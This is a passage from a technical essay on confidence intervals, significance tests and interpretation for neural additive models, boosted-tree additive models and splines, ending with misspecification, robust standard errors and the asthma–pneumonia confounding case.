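| 2 | 92.2% | 80.1% | 49.0% | 64.6% |
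| 3 | 93.5% | 64.2% | 29.4% | 47.6% |
| 4 | 89.5% | 53.3% | 48.5% | 64.5% |

The neural intervals had less than 95% coverage in every setting but came closer to 95% than the spline intervals did. The splines have fewer parameters, which are easier to interpret. On the three harder surfaces, the other methods' errors grew mainly because their bias increased. Spline coverage theory requires bias to be a modest part of the error, and a smooth surface with sharp local features can violate that condition.

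The comparison doesn't establish that networks generally give better intervals. The rival methods used settings from earlier publications, while Helmersson and colleagues developed the network's settings in preliminary simulations. The comparison also covered only effects over two dimensions, which are harder for splines to fit than a typical single-feature curve.

In another experiment, they fitted five correlated exposures together, one of which had no effect. The intervals for that exposure contained zero at 95.5% of the points, which is encouraging, but coverage for the other four was again too low. The experiment also used only one pattern of correlation, and the Laplace part still holds the other exposures' curves fixed. The intervals are pointwise, so they don't support claims about a whole curve.

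### Averaging trees instead of adding them

An ordinary EBM is a sum of trees that depend on one another, so the distribution of the final curve is hard to derive. Fang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines*, make the problem tractable by replacing the sum with a running average. In round b, the program fits a new tree t to what the whole model leaves unexplained and updates the feature's curve:

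f ← ((b − 1)/b) · f + (λ/b) · t

Averaging the trees shrinks the curve by a known factor that depends on the learning rate λ. Suppose the true contribution at some point is 10, λ is 1, and the trees can reproduce any residual perfectly. If the current average is f, a new tree fits the residual 10 − f. The average settles where it equals a typical new tree, so f = 10 − f, which gives f = 5. The program then multiplies the curve by (1 + λ)/λ, which is 2 here, to recover 10.

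A tree's prediction at x is the average residual among the records in the same leaf. Over many trees, the influence of a record on the curve at x depends on how often the two fall into the same leaf. This frequency is a kernel, a measure of similarity between points, and the averaged model converges to a kernel ridge regression, a penalised regression built from such similarities. In that limit, the curve before rescaling is a weighted sum of the outcomes:

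f̂_j(x) = Σ r_i(x) y_i

If the weights don't depend on the outcomes, the variance of this sum is σ² Σ r_i(x)². With 30 observations that each have a weight of 1/30, for example, it is σ²/30, the usual variance of an average. Fang and colleagues prove a central limit theorem for each shape function, so in large samples the error follows a bell curve and the 95% interval is

(1/c) · [f̂_j(x) ± 1.96 · σ̂ · √(Σ r_i(x)²)], with c = λ/(1 + λ)

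The interval narrows with the cube root of the sample size, so halving its width takes eight times as many records, compared with four times as many for a coefficient in a linear model. Convergence is slower because the only assumptions about the curve are that it has no jumps and that its slope is limited.

EBMs sort each feature into bins, usually at most 255 or 511, and records in the same bin have the same similarities. Fang and colleagues can therefore compute the weights by solving equations whose size depends on the number of bins, instead of handling a matrix with a row for every record. Once the model is trained, computing an interval takes about as much computation for two million records as for 2,000.

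They also offer an interval for the curve that retraining the model on an independent dataset would produce. It is √2 times as wide as the confidence interval, because both the old and the new curve contain sampling error. This interval shows how stable the curve is under retraining, whereas the confidence interval shows how far the curve may be from the true one.

To test coverage, Fang and colleagues simulated 2,000 records from a known additive function and repeated this 50 times. They report that the confidence intervals for the average outcome had close to the intended coverage, and that the intervals for the separate curves also performed well. The intervals for a retrained model contained the new result somewhat too often. This is only a rough check, because with 50 repetitions an estimate of 95% coverage at a single point has a standard error of about 3 percentage points.

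The theory has demanding conditions:

- The outcome must follow an additive model with independent noise of constant variance. Yes-or-no outcomes are left for future work.
- The way a tree divides the feature must not depend on the outcomes that determine its leaf values. A program can ensure this by filling the leaves from separate data.
- After an initial period, the shapes of the trees must come from a fixed distribution.
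- For the fast version, which fits all features in parallel with λ near 1, the centred functions of different features must be nearly uncorrelated. In other words, there must be almost no concurvity.

Fang and colleagues write that their algorithms tend to work well even when the conditions on tree construction fail. Violating the concurvity condition is more worrying, because the rescaling depends on it. Suppose we add an exact copy of the first feature to the example above. Both trees fit 10 − 2f, so each curve settles at 10/3. After doubling, each contributes about 6.7, and the model predicts about 13.3 instead of 10. An interval around either curve would be centred in the wrong place.

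The parallel version converges without the condition on concurvity if its learning rate is one divided by the number of features, but it then loses its speed advantage, and copied features would still distort the rescaled curves. Another version leaves out a feature's earlier trees when fitting that feature's next tree, and it needs no rescaling. Its condition allows some overlap between features, but less as features are added. With eight features, the correlation between any function of one feature and any function of another would have to stay below roughly 1/7. In the California data, households and bedrooms are far more closely related than that.

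Bias can also remain in large samples. The theory requires leaf width to shrink at about the same rate as the standard error, so a sloping curve changes across a leaf by an amount similar to the standard error. Averaging over differently placed leaves cancels much of the resulting bias where the curve is nearly straight, but less near a kink or at the edge of the data.

### Dropout in neuralGAM

The R package neuralGAM lets users compute intervals for additive networks in a few lines of code. It trains one network per feature by backfitting and obtains the intervals from Monte Carlo dropout (Ortega-Fernandez and Sestelo, 2026, *neuralGAM*). Dropout switches off random units during training to prevent overfitting. Programs normally turn it off for prediction, but neuralGAM keeps it on, runs each network many times and centres the resulting curves. The interval at x extends 1.96 standard deviations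 of these curves' heights to either side of the feature's curve. For features that enter as straight lines, the package uses ordinary standard errors instead.

A simple calculation shows how much the dropout intervals depend on a setting. Suppose the last hidden layer has 100 units that each contribute 0.01 to a height of 1. If the program drops each unit with probability p and scales up the rest to compensate, the variance of the height is

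100 · 0.01² · p/(1 − p)

The standard deviation is 0.033 for p = 0.1 and 0.1 for p = 0.5, so the second interval is three times as wide around the same curve. The formula doesn't include the sample size, so two networks with these same weights would have equally wide intervals even if one were trained on 500 records and the other on 500,000. Training with dropout influences the weights, and under suitable settings the procedure approximates a Bayesian calculation, but it doesn't ensure that the interval's width matches the sampling uncertainty.

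Under concurvity, the errors in two correlated features' curves tend to have opposite signs. The dropout passes can't reproduce this relation because the program switches off units in separate networks independently. A plot from neuralGAM may also show a standard error for a linear term next to a dropout interval for a curve, although the two have different justifications.

### Refitting the model to resampled data

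The bootstrap is the general fallback because it needs no model-specific formula. The analyst repeats the whole fitting procedure, including early stopping and centring, on a few hundred datasets of the original size, resampled with replacement. The spread of the fitted curves at each x estimates the standard error. If two features can account for the same effect, the refits divide it between them in different ways, which correctly widens both intervals.

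Bootstrap intervals were available for additive networks before 2023. Ortega-Fernandez and Sestelo cite 2019 work by Brás-Geraldes and colleagues that used them for shallow additive networks. Fang and colleagues describe bootstrapping as the existing way to measure uncertainty in EBMs, but call it computationally intensive and only heuristically justified. As with penalised splines, bootstrapping also does not account for the bias of the fitted curve.

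Refitting to subsamples drawn without replacement is closely related, but it requires a correction because the subsamples overlap. For an average of n records, the correction multiplies the standard deviation across subsamples of size r by √(r/(n − r)). In the earlier example with seven-eighths of the 100 house sales, the factor is √7, which turns the standard deviation of 1,900 dollars into the standard error of 5,000. With random halves, the factor is 1, so no correction is needed.

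This factor isn't enough for networks, because it would also magnify the noise from random starts. Meng and Li (2025), in *Inference for Deep Neural Network Estimators in Generalized Nonparametric Models*, use a variance formula that essentially measures how much the prediction changes when a given record is in the subsample. The effects of random starts don't depend on any particular record, so they largely average out over many networks. A further correction removes the error left by using a limited number of networks. The result is a confidence interval for the expected outcome at a chosen x, based on the average of the networks. The method also covers yes-or-no outcomes and counts.

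The method applies to unrestricted networks, which have no separate curves to plot. Its theory assumes that the true function is built from smooth pieces, that most of the network's possible weights are zero, and that training comes close to the best fit.

*Beyond Consistency* (2026) extends the approach to survival times. It also proves that the errors at several points jointly follow a normal distribution, which allows intervals for differences between predictions. If two areas have incomes a and b but are otherwise identical, an additive model's predictions for them differ by f_income(b) − f_income(a) before any link function, so an interval for this difference is an interval for the change in the income curve from a to b. The theorem covers a different model, but it illustrates that such an interval doesn't require interpretable weights.

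### Significance tests for networks

The test of Horel and Giesecke uses the average squared slope of the prediction with respect to feature j:

λ̂_j = (1/n) Σ (∂f̂(x_i)/∂x_j)²

In an additive model, this statistic is the average squared slope of the feature's own curve. It is zero only if the curve is flat at every observation. Training software already calculates the required derivatives. Horel and Giesecke show, for networks with one hidden layer whose width grows with the sample size, that the suitably scaled statistic approaches a mixture of chi-square distributions when the feature has no effect. Their proof doesn't extend to deeper networks, so it doesn't cover the three-layer subnetworks of the NAM for the housing data.

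They simulated 100,000 records with eight features, the last of which had no effect, and repeated the test on 250 datasets. The test detected all seven real effects every time, while an ordinary t-test in a linear model reliably detected only the linear one. The false positive rate for the eighth feature depended on how they approximated the null distribution. At the 5% level, a series formula produced false positives in 35% of datasets, while an approximation based on 500 random networks produced none.

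A test that never gives a false alarm at the 5% level may be too conservative, but this simulation couldn't reveal any loss of power because the real effects were so easy to detect. The noise had a standard deviation of only 0.01, and in one fitted network the statistic for the weakest real effect was about 2,400 times that of the useless feature. In an application to 76,247 house sales in Merced County, California, 64 of 68 features were significant, as expected with a sample that large.

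Mandel and Barnett (2024), in *Permutation-Based Hypothesis Testing for Neural Networks*, use the same statistic but obtain its null distribution by retraining. They shuffle the feature's values among the records, which destroys any relation with the outcome, then retrain the network and recalculate the statistic. They repeat this 500 times, and the p-value is the share of shuffled datasets whose statistic is larger than the one from the real data. The method works for networks of any depth, and they suggest applying it to NAMs.

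Shuffling a feature also destroys its relation to the other features. In the unshuffled data, the model can attribute part of one feature's effect to a correlated feature that has no effect of its own. It cannot do this after shuffling, so the null distribution is too narrow and the test rejects a true null hypothesis too often. In simulations with 500 records, a test at the 5% level rejected a true null hypothesis in 5% of datasets when the features were independent, 9% when the average absolute correlation was 0.13, and 32% when it was 0.60.

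Their second test, for whether an effect is linear, suggests a remedy. It first fits an additive model in which the feature has a linear effect, then shuffles that model's residuals and adds them back to its predictions. This leaves the features and their correlations unchanged. The test had an error rate of 5% with independent features and detected four kinds of nonlinear effect in 86% to 100% of datasets. To test for any effect at all, an analyst could similarly leave the feature out of the first model and shuffle the residuals. This is close to the simulation proposed for the SNAM and also requires retraining the network hundreds of times.

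### Comparing the routes

For smooth effects, penalised splines still have the strongest combination of support from theory and simulations and light computation. The table compares them with the other ways to get an interval around a curve.

| Route | Support for its validity | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalised spline | Coverage theory and many simulations | One fit | Bias at sharp changes |
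| Laplace approximation (Bouchiat and colleagues) | Bayesian argument with several approximations | One training run and a matrix for each subnetwork | Treats the other curves as known |
| Last layer plus restarts (Helmersson and colleagues) | 85% to 94% coverage in simulations | A few training runs | Treats much of each network as fixed |
| Averaged trees (Fang and colleagues) | Central limit theorem and a small simulation | One training run and matrices the size of the bins | Correlated features |
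| Dropout (neuralGAM) | Approximate Bayesian argument | One training run and many predictions | Width depends on the dropout rate |
| Bootstrap | General argument, heuristic for trees and networks | Hundreds of training runs | Doesn't correct bias |

*Effect-Wise Inference for Smoothing Spline ANOVA on Tensor-Product Sobolev Space* (2026) derives pointwise intervals for both single-feature curves and joint terms, and finds that joint terms need only slightly wider intervals in large samples. *SCAN* (2026) proves that each estimated component of an additive network approaches the true one as the data grow, if the components are uniquely defined. This result is a necessary step towards intervals, but it doesn't give their width. *Distance-Aware Error for Spline Networks* (2025) develops an uncertainty estimate for networks made of spline layers. The estimate depends on the distance from the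 training data, so it can help detect extrapolation, but distance alone doesn't determine sampling error.

A user can test any of these intervals without understanding the weights. One quick check is to retrain the model on a random quarter of the records. The standard error should roughly double for a model with a fixed set of basis functions, and grow by a factor of about 1.6 for averaged trees, which converge at a cube-root rate. If the interval's width hardly changes, it doesn't measure sampling uncertainty. The user can also compare the interval with the spread of about 50 bootstrap refits, which would reveal intervals that are too narrow because they ignore concurvity.

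The most informative check is the coverage simulation suggested for the SNAM, which treats the fitted curves as the truth. With 300 repetitions, it estimates the coverage at one point to within about 2.5 percentage points. This may take minutes for a spline, but a large NAM has to be trained 300 times. The clearest practical advantage of a small model is that checking its intervals this way is feasible.

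### How far the 2023 claim survives

The claim that a NAM permits nothing beyond a plot is false. The bootstrap could already provide approximate intervals in 2023, and later methods do so with less computation. The claim was closer to true of the tools that came with the original NAM, which offered an ensemble of curves but no calibrated interval or test. None of the newer methods for NAMs yet combines a proof of coverage with little computation and a full treatment of correlated features.

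The reason Luber and colleagues give needs the larger correction. The Laplace methods and the averaged trees all turn the fitted curve into something close to a linear model, using the slopes J(x), the units of the last hidden layer or how often records share a leaf. These quantities are enough to calculate the variance, even though people can't interpret them as they would the height of a curve at a knot.

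If a SNAM has fixed knots, its curves are exactly linear in their weights. J(x) is then the list of basis functions, and the linearisation that Bouchiat and colleagues need for a NAM introduces no error. If the SNAM learns its knots, its curves are no longer linear in all their parameters, and an interval that accounts for the moving knots needs either the same kind of approximation as a NAM or a bootstrap.

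## From the fitted model to the process

Even a correct interval and a tiny p-value for a fitted curve concern only the curve that the same kind of model would approach with unlimited data. That curve can still misdescribe houses or patients, because the real effects are not additive or because something outside the model produced the pattern. Zhang and colleagues warn that papers often present their shape functions as descriptions of the real world.

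### When effects do not add up

Take two independent features, each with a mean of zero, and let the outcome be exactly

y = x1 · x2

Suppose the outcome is the product of two independent features, x1 and x2, each with an average of zero. An additive model can't represent a product, so with unlimited data it converges to the best additive approximation, the sum of curves with the smallest average squared error. Because the features are independent, each centred curve is the average outcome at each value of the feature, minus the overall average. At x1 = 3, the average outcome is 3 times the average of x2, which is zero. The same is true at every other value of x1 and at every value of x2, so both curves are flat even though the two features together completely determine the outcome.

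The curves also depend on how the features are distributed. If x2 had a mean of 1, the average outcome at x1 = 3 would be 3, and the curve for x1 would be a line with a slope of 1. If x2 had a mean of −1, the slope would be −1. Two analysts who studied this process in different regions could therefore report opposite effects of x1. Both effects could be highly significant, and both could be correct estimates of the best additive approximation in their region.

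Correlation can create shapes that exist nowhere in the process. Suppose x1 and x2 follow bell curves with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5. The best additive approximation is then

0.5 + 0.4(x1² − 1) + 0.4(x2² − 1)

The fitted model's two U-shaped curves explain 64% of the outcome's variance, so they would be significant on any test in a sample of moderate size. Yet for any fixed x2, the outcome is linear in x1. Concurvity does not cause this mismatch, because no other pair of centred curves fits as well.

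*Local linear smoothing in additive models as data projection* (Hiabu, Mammen and Meyer, 2022) interprets one way of fitting additive models as a projection of the data onto a space of functions. The result depends on both what is projected and the distribution of the features.

*Assumption Lean Regression* (Berk, Buja and colleagues, 2018) describes the same problem for straight lines. Income might rise with education along the same curve for men and women, while the men and women in an industry have different levels of education. An analyst who fits a straight line to each group will then get different slopes and may conclude that education affects men's and women's incomes differently. *Models as Approximations II* (2016) extends the argument to regression in general. A flexible curve would avoid this mistake because it can bend, but no single-feature curve can represent an interaction.

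### What robust standard errors repair

A wrong model form can also distort the standard errors. Suppose an analyst fits a linear model to y = x1 · x2, where x1 and x2 are independent standard normal features. The best slopes are zero. The usual formula gives each estimated slope a variance of 1/n for n records. The true variance is 3/n, because the residuals tend to be largest where x1 is far from zero, and those records have the most influence on its slope. An analyst testing at the 5% level would therefore find a nonzero slope for x1 in 26% of samples.

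Robust standard errors, also called sandwich standard errors, use the size of each record's own residual r_i:

V = (XᵀX)⁻¹ (Σ r_i² x_i x_iᵀ) (XᵀX)⁻¹

Here x_i lists the feature values of record i, and X stacks these lists for all records. The same correction repaired the empirical Fisher matrix in the earlier example with uneven noise. In large samples it gives the correct 3/n and brings the false alarm rate back to 5%. Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014) emphasise in *Models as Approximations, Part I* that the correction remains valid when the average outcome doesn't follow a straight line. They also point out that the fitted line then varies between samples even without noise, because each sample contains different feature values.

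The correction can change conclusions. In Buja and colleagues' regression analysis of homelessness in 505 Los Angeles census tracts, the estimates for commercial and industrial land use were 2.7 and 2.8 standard errors from zero by the usual formula, but only 1.9 and 1.5 with robust standard errors. The correction doesn't always make an analysis more cautious. For median income, the robust standard error was 42% smaller than the usual one.

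Robust standard errors don't change what the model estimates. In the product example, a test that uses them would fail to detect an effect of x1 in 95% of samples, even though x1 matters a great deal. *Interpretation of Linear Regression Coefficients under Mean Model Miss-Specification* (2014) calls the meaning of such coefficients rather unclear and tries to clarify it. Robust standard errors also assume independent records and a large sample, and a few outliers can make them unreliable. They don't remove the bias from a smoothing penalty.

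### Checking additivity

The simplest check is to compare the additive model's prediction error with that of a model that allows interactions. In the product example, the difference would be large. Plotted against x1 alone, the residuals would spread out as x1 moves away from zero. An analyst could mistake this for uneven noise, because the average residual is zero at every value of x1. Residuals are therefore worth plotting against pairs of features too.

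*The Quadrilateral Loss* provides a direct measure of interaction in a fitted model. Take two values a and a′ of one feature, and two settings b and b′ of all the others, and calculate

f(a, b) − f(a′, b) − f(a, b′) + f(a′, b′)

The expression f(a, u) − f(a′, u) − f(a, u′) + f(a′, u′) tests whether a function f is additive. Here a and a′ are two values of one feature, and u and u′ are two settings of all the other features. If f is additive, every contribution appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so the result is zero. Conversely, if the result is zero for every feature and every choice of values, f is additive. For the product f(x, y) = xy, with a = u = 1 and a′ = u′ = −1, the result is 4, so the product is not additive.

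In an unrestricted network trained on the California data, the average square of this difference was 0.86. A mild penalty removed 91% of it and raised the mean squared error by only 0.008, from 0.370. Removing almost all of it raised the error to 0.470. Most of the interaction the network had learned was therefore unnecessary for prediction, but a strictly additive model was clearly less accurate. The measure is less reliable when features are correlated, because some of the four points may be combinations that never occur, and a large difference may then come from extrapolation.

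### Asthma and pneumonia

Even if the effects are additive, a curve describes an association. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a multi-institution project from the mid-1990s that used machine learning to predict which pneumonia patients would die. The aim was for hospitals to admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset against 0.77 for logistic regression. A less accurate method produced readable rules, one of which associated asthma with a lower risk of dying.

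Pneumonia patients with a history of asthma died at a lower rate than the general population. Doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, but they thought this pattern was probably real. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked well enough to produce the lower death rate. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the doctors added that people with asthma probably pay more attention to their breathing and seek help sooner.

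Invented numbers show how this can happen.

| Patients | Share given intensive care | Deaths with it | Deaths without it | Deaths overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 90% | 6% | 20% | 7.4% |
| No asthma | 10% | 4% | 12% | 11.2% |

At either level of care, patients with asthma die more often than patients without it, yet overall they die less often. With 1,000 patients with asthma and 10,000 without, the p-value for the overall difference would be well below 0.001, and more patients would make it smaller. A test could only have confirmed the association, and explaining it required knowledge of how hospitals treat asthma.

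In textbook confounding, a third variable influences both the feature and the outcome, as temperature influences both air pollution and deaths. In the pneumonia case, asthma instead affects treatment, which in turn affects survival. Asthma may even have lowered a patient's risk under the care that hospitals then provided. But the project needed a prediction of what would happen if a hospital sent the patient home, and its data contained little evidence about that.

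Whether the model is right therefore depends on its use. In slides for a talk, Caruana (2022) says such a model is good for health insurers, who want to predict deaths under existing care, but needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment.

The project chose logistic regression over the neural networks. Its members knew how to correct the networks for asthma, for example by retraining them without asthma patients, but they worried about similar patterns that they couldn't see. If pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, a network might have learned to recommend sending them home.

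Caruana and colleagues later fitted an additive model with joint terms to 14,199 patients from the same project, of whom 10.9% had died. The asthma term was again negative. The additive form probably did not cause this, since the AUC was 0.854 without joint terms, 0.858 with ten, and 0.846 for random forests. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, and the researchers suspect the same cause.

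An additive model is easy to repair because an expert can delete the asthma term or redraw it. But the data can't show how high a redrawn term should be, and deleting the term treats asthma as harmless, which the doctors didn't believe.

### Spread and shape

A feature can matter without changing the average outcome. Suppose two kinds of area both have an average house price of $200,000, but the standard deviation is $20,000 in the first and $60,000 in the second. If prices follow a bell curve, 0.6% of houses in the first kind cost less than $150,000, compared with 20% in the second. A model of the average would correctly show no effect, but a lender who relied on it would miss a large difference in risk.

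Distributional additive models give each parameter of the outcome's distribution its own sum of curves:

θ_k = h_k(β_k + Σ f_{k,j}(x_j))

For a bell curve, θ_1 is the mean μ and θ_2 is the standard deviation σ. The function h_k keeps each parameter in its permitted range, so that σ is always positive. Thielmann, Kruse and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Additive Models for Location Scale and Shape*, build such models from neural networks, with either one network per feature or one for each combination of feature and parameter. For a bell curve, training minimises the average of

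log σ + (y − μ)² / (2σ²)

A larger σ reduces the penalty for large errors but increases the first term for every record, so the model predicts a wide spread only where errors tend to be large.

In the model fitted to the California data, prices vary much more where median income is high, and less far from the large cities. A NAM that predicts only the mean can't show this. Thielmann and colleagues also simulated data from a distribution with four parameters, and across 150 runs their model recovered the features' effects on all four.

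Their benchmark overstates the advantage. It compares negative log-likelihoods, where lower is better, and on the housing data their two versions scored 2,329 and 2,667, against 4,202 for an EBM and 4,251 for a NAM. But the EBM and NAM predict only the mean, and for such models the benchmark sets σ to the standard deviation of all prices instead of that of the model's errors. The published scores correspond to typical errors of about 0.45 standard deviations for the EBM and 0.47 for the NAM. Using those values as σ would have given scores of roughly 2,500 and 2,750, so most of the gap would disappear.

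The predicted spread describes how much prices differ among areas, though it is easy to mistake for a confidence band around the average price. More data would narrow a confidence band, but prices in expensive areas would still differ from one another. The analyst must also choose the family of distributions, and Thielmann and colleagues acknowledge that this choice can strongly influence the results.

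### Whether parameters must carry meaning

Luber and colleagues base their argument on interpretable parameters. Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, challenge the idea that scientific conclusions require such parameters. In their example, which uses real data on Portuguese pupils, an imaginary researcher asks how grades in Portuguese relate to grades in mathematics. In a linear model, each extra point in Portuguese is associated with 0.77 more points in mathematics, with an interval from 0.63 to 0.91. Each coefficient represents something in the world. A neural network that uses all the recorded features predicts better, with a squared error of 8.9 compared with 16.0 for the linear model, but its weights have no particular meaning.

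Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the network can still represent the world as a whole. The function with the smallest expected squared error is the average outcome given the features, which is a property of the process. A well-trained network approximates this function whatever its weights mean. They propose five steps for learning from it:

1. Express the question as a quantity, such as the average mathematics grade of pupils with a given grade in Portuguese.
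2. Check that a perfect predictor, together with knowledge of how the features are distributed, would determine the answer.
3. Define the calculation that turns the predictor into the answer. Here it averages the predictions over all pupils with that grade in Portuguese.
4. Estimate the result from the available data.
5. Measure the uncertainty, including the uncertainty from training the model.

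The first step matters for additive models too, because a shape function describes only one of several relationships between a feature and the outcome. Suppose a price depends on x1 alone, and x2 has a correlation of 0.9 with it. The curve for x2 is correctly flat, because x2 makes no difference once x1 is known. But a buyer who knows only x2 would also be correct to guess a higher price when x2 is higher.

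In *Relating the Partial Dependence Plot and Permutation Feature Importance*, Molnar, Freiesleben and colleagues (2023) analyze partial dependence as a statistical estimate. Partial dependence is the model's average prediction when one feature is set to the same value in every record. In an additive model without a transforming link, it equals the feature's shape function plus a constant, so their results also apply to the curves of a NAM. They define the true partial dependence as the same calculation applied to the real average outcome. If the fitted models are correct on average over repeated samples, their partial dependence is too.

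Freiesleben and colleagues concede that this condition is strong and untestable. An additive model can violate it whenever there are interactions. In the product example with a correlation of 0.5, the true partial dependence of x1 is flat, but the additive model's curve is U-shaped.

Molnar and colleagues also compute intervals from 15 refits to resampled data. In simulations, they checked how often nominal 95% intervals contained the average curve over refits, which is a measure of stability. The intervals did so 33% to 59% of the time without a correction for the overlap between the samples, and 80% to 98% of the time with it. When the simulated process was linear and the models could represent it, the corrected intervals contained the true values 95% to 97% of the time.

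*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) defends models that people can understand directly. Rudin argues that a simpler model that imitated an opaque one perfectly could replace it, so any real imitation must sometimes differ from the original. It may also use different features. The news organisation ProPublica used a linear model that included race to approximate COMPAS, a proprietary risk score for defendants, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on race only through race's correlations with age and criminal history.

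She also disputes that understandable models are necessarily less accurate. Three short rules, based on age, sex and earlier offences, predicted new arrests about as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. In a project on failures of New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The larger gains came from interpreting the results, which let the team correct the data and discover false assumptions about how the data had arisen.

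Freiesleben and colleagues answer that an accurate, understandable model would be preferable, but that nobody can build one for many complex phenomena. Partial dependence also partly escapes Rudin's objection to imitations, because the program computes it from the model itself. But it is only a summary, and in the product example with independent features, even a perfect model has flat partial dependence for both features. Rudin suggests calling such results "trends" or "summaries of predictions", and these names fit them well.

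An additive model, whether a NAM or a SNAM, avoids much of this dispute because its curves are the whole model. To spot the problem with asthma, the doctors had to see that asthma lowered the predicted risk, which they could have done with a NAM without interpreting its weights.

### Four sentences about asthma

The pneumonia data could give rise to four statements that sound alike but need different evidence.

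1. "The model predicts a lower risk for a patient with asthma than for an otherwise identical patient without it." The fitted term is enough to establish this.

2. "If we refitted the model to new patients from the same hospitals, the asthma term would again be negative." This needs a valid interval or a set of refits that reflects sampling variation, and the interval must allow for correlated features such as chronic lung disease. The hospitals must also keep treating patients the same way.

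3. "Among pneumonia patients who were alike in the other recorded features, those with asthma died less often." This needs the same evidence as the previous sentence, plus a check that the model form is adequate. In particular, the analyst should test whether the asthma effect changes with age or other features. If it does, the sentence may be true on average but false for some groups.

4. "Asthma causes a lower risk of dying from pneumonia." This sentence has no clear meaning until someone specifies the treatment. For the effect under the hospitals' usual care, the analyst has to account for common causes of asthma and death, and must not hold constant anything that asthma itself affects, perhaps including the oxygen level in the blood. Freiesleben and colleagues note that partial dependence equals a causal effect under conditions of this kind, provided that the model predicts the average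 outcome correctly. For the effect without intensive care, the analyst would need comparable patients with and without asthma who did not receive it. A trial that withheld care would be unethical, so the evidence would have to come from medical knowledge or from hospitals with different admission practices.
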